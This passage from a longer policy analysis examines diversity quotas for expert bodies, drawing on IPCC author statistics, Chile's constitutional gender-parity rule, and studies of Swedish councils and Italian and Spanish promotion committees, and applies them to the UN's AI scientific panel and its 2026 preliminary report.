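The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the closest precedent for the UN's AI panel, also states its balance rules mostly as aims. Its first report, in 1990, had around 100 authors. Fewer than 10 per cent were women and fewer than 20 per cent worked at institutions in the global south, according to Carbon Brief's *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*. The figures for the two latest assessments come from IPCC (2025):

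| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and review editors | 721 | 664 |
| Countries | more than 90 | 111 |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |

A later progress report on gender, IPCC (2026), gives women's share in the sixth assessment as 44 per cent. That is probably a slip, since 44 per cent is the earlier announcement's figure for developing countries. For the seventh assessment, the progress report gives women's share of authors by working group: 43 per cent on physical science, 51.8 per cent on impacts and adaptation, and 41.6 per cent on cutting emissions. An AI panel could likewise have 19 women but few of them working on the technical chapters.

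The IPCC's geographical balance, like the UN panel's, looks weaker when members are counted by where they work rather than by citizenship. In *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, published by Carbon Brief, Tandon (2025) counted half the authors as citizens of the global south but only 42 per cent as working there. Britain has the most authors, 59, and 28 of them are citizens of other countries. According to scientists whom Carbon Brief interviewed, applying through a northern institution is often the easier route for researchers from the global south. Anyone can make this comparison for the IPCC because it lists both countries for each author, whereas the UN lists only one.

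Saudi Arabia shows the opposite pattern, with 13 authors at its institutions but only five Saudi citizens. The 13 include five from a petroleum research centre and an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco. Tandon includes all 13 in the global south's share when counting by workplace. A body can therefore become more balanced by region while adding members from an industry with a stake in its findings.

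Governments control much of the nomination process for the IPCC. Most applicants go through a national office, often in an environment ministry, which forwards only some of the names. The IPCC's leaders then chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees, about one in six. *Order of scientific assessment*, a study of how the IPCC writes its reports, notes that some qualified experts don't hear of the process, aren't nominated or live in countries that submit no nominations. In 2025, Donald Trump reportedly ordered scientists at the US ocean and atmosphere agency to stop work on IPCC assessments. The agency had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one, listed as retired, in the seventh. An open call like the UN's is less exposed to this kind of government control.

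### Chile's parity rule

Chile had a stricter rule than any of these. In May 2021, its voters elected a convention of 155 people to draft a new constitution. Voters in 28 districts filled 138 seats, and a parallel election filled the other 17, which the law reserved for ten Indigenous groups (Cembrano, Correa and colleagues, 2024, *Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems*).

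Ponce de León Solís (2021) describes the two stages of the gender rule. Every list had to begin with a woman and then alternate between men and women, and officials could reject a party's whole list in a district if it did not. Each district then had to elect as many women as men, or differ by one if it had an odd number of seats. Chileans vote for individuals, so a balanced list can still produce unbalanced winners. When that happened, the winner with the fewest votes from the over-represented sex lost the seat to the most popular unelected candidate of the other sex from the same list. In one example, a list wins three seats and its top candidates are men with 800, 770 and 640 votes, so a woman with 620 votes replaces the third man.

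The rule helped men more often than women, though supporters saw it as a way to get more women elected. The correction gave seven seats to men and five to women, according to Reuters' *Chile's women shine in constitution vote* (2021). The final result was 77 women and 78 men (Euronews, 2021). If the count of corrections is complete, 79 women and 76 men would have won without them. The Week's *Chile* (2021) puts the number of women before the correction at 84, which is the total one gets by adding back the seven women who lost seats without subtracting the five who gained them.

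A critic quoted by Euronews said that the rule had worked as a 50 per cent cap on women. Any exact quota for two groups has this effect, because a minimum for one group limits the seats left for the other. A rule that gave women at least half the seats, with no minimum for men, would not have removed any women.

The rule also changed more seats than national parity required. Applying parity in each district took twelve replacements, whereas one would have been enough to move from 79 women and 76 men to 78 and 77. A UN panel that required gender balance within each region or field of expertise, as well as overall, could likewise displace many people even if the panel as a whole were already nearly balanced.

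Rules on candidate lists and rules on the result also depended on each other. *Apportionment with Parity Constraints* (Mathieu and Verdugo, 2021) gives an example with 16 seats and two parties. One party has eight women and six men as candidates, and the other has one of each, so there are only seven men when parity requires eight. Chile avoided this by making parties put up enough candidates of both sexes. An AI panel cannot order anyone to apply, so it has to check whether its pool has enough candidates to meet the quotas.

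The reserved seats had no such link to the party lists, since they were decided by separate voters' rolls and candidates. Cembrano and colleagues suggest including ethnicity in a single calculation with list, district and gender. With several unrelated targets, it may be impossible to meet them all exactly using whole seats, so the totals need some slack. If totals of kind i may miss their targets by up to α_i seats, the researchers prove that a solution exists whenever there is one that allows fractions of seats and the sum of 1/(α_i + 2) over all the kinds is at most 1.

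With three kinds of target, a solution can keep the first exactly if the second may miss by up to one seat and the third by up to four, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. This also applies to a panel with exact quotas on three attributes. In the pool of eight, the quotas that no panel could meet had a solution in fractions, and missing one quota by a single seat was enough. Simulated elections the size of Chile's needed less slack than the theorem allows. Most needed none, and the rest missed the gender totals, usually by one seat.

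### Whether quality falls

The best evidence on quality comes from the Swedish councils. Besley and colleagues measured politicians' competence by comparing their earnings with those of people of the same age, occupation, education and location, using records for the whole population. They classed a politician as competent if this difference was above the median for elected politicians in the same party. Among men, higher values on this measure go with higher scores on the military's cognitive tests and higher leadership ratings from psychologists, which supports using it even though earnings are an odd way to judge competence.

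The quota raised women's share of seats by up to 30 points in some places and hardly at all in others, so the researchers could compare the two. Where the increase was ten points larger, the proportion of competent men rose by a further 4.4 points, from a base of about 50 per cent. The proportion of competent women showed no clear change, with a margin of error from a fall of about 3.4 points to a rise of about 4.8. The study therefore rules out a large fall but not a modest one. Among all the party's councillors, the proportion who were competent rose by about 2.9 points.

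The main analysis left out about 60 branches that a woman already led and 20 that did not fully apply the quota, but the results held when the researchers put them back. The gain lasted three elections, or twelve years, and then disappeared.

Besley and colleagues explain the improvement with a model in which weak party leaders avoid promoting able colleagues who might replace them. The quota disrupted this, some mediocre male leaders left, and their successors chose better candidates. A quota should not have this effect on a UN panel, because its members cannot take the Secretary-General's job. The Swedish gain is therefore no reason to expect quotas to improve an AI panel, but it does show that a quota need not lower standards if the seats were not already going to the most able people. How far that applies to an AI panel depends on how much its reviewers favour people they know or undervalue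 people they don't.

In Chile, votes can stand in for merit scores, although they measure popularity. Mathieu and Verdugo prove that the correction rule elects the candidates with the most votes in total among all groups that satisfy parity and give each party its proportional share. Within those limits, no other way of choosing the replacements would have wasted fewer votes. But the limits themselves had a cost. Cembrano and colleagues compared the real rule with alternatives, leaving out the reserved seats:

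| Method | Average votes per elected candidate |
|---|---|
| The real rule, with parity in each district | 14,126 |
| Parity across the country, with a seat for each district's top candidate | 14,406 |
| Parity across the country, ignoring party shares | 15,227 |

The vote total under the real rule was about 7 per cent lower than under the last method, but that loss comes from party shares and district-level parity combined. Every row keeps some form of parity, so the table does not show the loss from parity alone.

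For the IPCC, there is no comparable measure of whether its authors became more or less able as they became more diverse.

### Whether new members change the decisions

Choosing members for balance may have little effect on what a body decides. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, tested this on national committees in Italy and Spain that decide which academics qualify for promotion. Both countries picked evaluators at random from eligible professors, so the number of women a candidate faced was partly luck. The data cover about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators.

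Men qualified slightly more often than women, with 38 per cent against 35 in Italy and 12 against 11 in Spain. After allowing for research output, the gap was about 1.5 percentage points in both countries. One more woman on a committee of five widened the gap by between 0.4 and 3.3 points in Italy and had an effect close to zero in Spain. Committees with more women chose candidates with neither better nor worse publication records, both before the evaluation and, in Spain, in the five years after it.

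Italy's 300,000 individual reports suggest why. Women on the committees rated female candidates slightly higher than the men did, but the difference could be due to chance. Men were harsher towards female candidates when the committee included a woman. Bagues and colleagues suggest that a woman's presence may make men feel free to be tougher or make them more conscious of being men, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

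The effect on men may not carry over to an AI panel with nearly equal numbers of men and women, because a third of the committees had no women, another third had one, and very few had a majority of women. Panel members also judge evidence rather than colleagues' careers. But on an AI panel too, a member's gender, and probably their nationality, is a poor guide to how they will vote.

Quotas also add to the workload of the people they are meant to help. About 21 per cent of full professors in the two countries are women. If every committee had to be 40 per cent female and drew only on full professors, a female professor would serve about two and a half times as often as a male one. Experts from regions with few AI researchers may face the same demand from every new AI body.

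Since its fourth assessment, the IPCC has settled each report's outline before choosing the authors, so they do not decide what the report will cover. For the seventh, governments agreed the outlines in February 2025, and the IPCC announced the authors in August. According to *Order of scientific assessment*, the working groups' leaders help shape an outline, along with scientists invited to a scoping meeting, many of whom took part in earlier assessments. Governments also approve the summaries at the end. A new author from Ghana can therefore influence a chapter's text but has much less say over whether the chapter exists.

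The IPCC's task group on gender drew a similar distinction in IPCC (2019), which called for action to ensure that women have a voice and chances to lead as well as seats. *Participant diversity*, a critical chapter on how the IPCC selects its authors, separates substantive reasons for diversity from instrumental ones. Roughly, substantive reasons concern what the panel will know, and instrumental reasons concern how well its report will be received. Author totals are mainly relevant to the instrumental reasons.

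Chile comes closest to a test of how quotas influence a text, because it tried twice to write a new constitution. The first convention's draft included rights to abortion and sexual health education, state funding for childcare and care of the elderly, and a duty on judges to apply a "gender perspective". Piscopo and Suárez Cao (2024), in *When women's presence is power*, call it thoroughly feminist. After voters rejected it, the parties set up a new process in 2023 with an elected council of 50, a commission of 24 experts and a committee of 14 jurists, each with equal numbers of men and women.

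According to Reyes-Housholder, Suárez-Cao and Arce-Riffo in *The Puzzle of Chile's Resilient Support for Gender Parity*, the experts put only weak parity provisions into Chile's second draft constitution, and council members then tried to remove some of its few equality measures. Both attempts had the same gender balance but produced very different texts. The second process gave parties much more control, made it harder for independents to win and dropped the seats reserved in advance for Indigenous groups. With so many changes at once, nobody can say which mattered most, but the number of women clearly did not determine the text. *Parity constitutionalism* links parity to the first draft's gender provisions but warns against assuming that parity will always have such an effect.

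The comparison is a reason to look at what an AI panel's report covers. A report from a panel with eight African members might not cover how AI performs in African languages or hospitals, and one from a panel with fewer might cover both.

### Whether people accept the result

Polls before Chile's constitutional convention suggested that its rules would make it popular. In December 2019, 92 per cent of respondents wanted equal numbers of men and women, and 89 per cent wanted seats for Indigenous groups. But in September 2022, 61.89 per cent of voters rejected the convention's draft constitution.

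The gender rules don't seem to have been why Chileans rejected the draft constitution. In a survey on the reasons for the rejection, 31 per cent pointed to how the delegates worked, 26 per cent to the draft's divisiveness and 14 per cent to its description of Chile as a state of several nations. Only 5 per cent mentioned women's rights. Parity also remained popular after the draft failed. That December, 59 per cent wanted it in every body that would write the next draft, against 29 per cent who did not.

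Lawmakers kept gender parity for the second attempt and dropped the reserved seats. Reyes-Housholder and colleagues argue that parity was an easy way to look legitimate, because parties could meet it within their own lists, whereas reserved seats and independents took seats away from them. The UN's text has a similar asymmetry. Every government can support a woman from its own country, so governments as a group give up little for gender balance, but giving a seat to one region takes it from another. This may partly explain why the UN panel is close to parity by gender and far from proportional by region, although nobody has published evidence on how those choices were made.

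### The UN panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Its findings cover seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance.

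The co-chairs presented it in similarly dark terms. Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Maria Ressa said that on the present path humanity would fail to realise AI's promised gains, according to Xinhua. The rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one does not affect whether they agree about AI.

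Guterres said that the report provides science "drawn from every region". The panel's members come from all five UN regions, but that doesn't show that the science does. A better test would be to check which countries the cited studies cover and who led the drafting in each of the seven areas. Access is also uneven, because the panel's website offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

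Four months is very short for an assessment of this kind. The IPCC appointed its authors in August 2025 and expects their first reports in mid-2028. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that long cycles leave time for extensive review, and that the panel's shorter briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The UN panel had good reason to hurry, since a three-year-old report on AI would be nearly useless, but a short schedule gives members who are new to this work less time to influence the text.

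Oweke's main argument is that too much government involvement in such a panel damages its scientific credibility, while too little makes its findings easy to ignore. He doubts that the panel can stay independent of the technology industry with company employees among its members. He also describes UN agencies competing for control of AI policy, which is why governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative help. His concerns are informed, but he published them on 10 June, three weeks before the report came out, so they are about the panel's design and not its work. The criticism described earlier, about funders and members' interests, came after publication but concerns the panel's procedures more than its findings.

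Even a thorough review of the findings would not show how the quotas affected the result, because no second panel of forty wrote the same report under different rules. If the report is good, a panel chosen on scores alone might have written one just as good, or a worse one. Comparing it with the International AI Safety Report would not settle the question, because that report has a different mandate and timetable, and Bengio chairs it too.

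The UN could help researchers see whether a reviewer's background changes the text. It could ask reviewers to assess drafts without knowing who wrote them, or use a lottery to assign equally qualified members to review different chapters, as Italy and Spain did with evaluators. The panel's next annual report, due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027, would be a good place to start.

### A checklist for a finished selection

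Selectors can check a finished panel before announcing it. The examples use the panel of A1, A2, B1 and B2, the highest-scoring one from the pool of eight under the relaxed quotas of two women, two Southerners and at most two people from industry.

1. **Rules met.** Count the members against every floor and cap, using the published definitions of nationality and affiliation. The example has two women, two Southerners and nobody from industry, so it passes.
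2. **Cost of each quota.** Compare the best panel's total score with and without each quota, keeping the others in force. In the example, only the South quota has a cost, which is 20 points.
3. **Missing combinations.** Make a table of gender by region, region by employer and so on, and look for empty cells. Both women in the example are Northern and both Southerners are men, so the panel meets its quotas without a single Southern woman or Northern man. For an AI panel, the table should also include workplace and field of expertise.
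4. **Unrepresented groups.** Use approval ballots from qualified applicants to look for groups whose lack of a member breaks justified representation. With the twelve narrow ballots used earlier, C1's three supporters are such a group, and the selectors would have to explain that the quotas leave no way to represent everyone.
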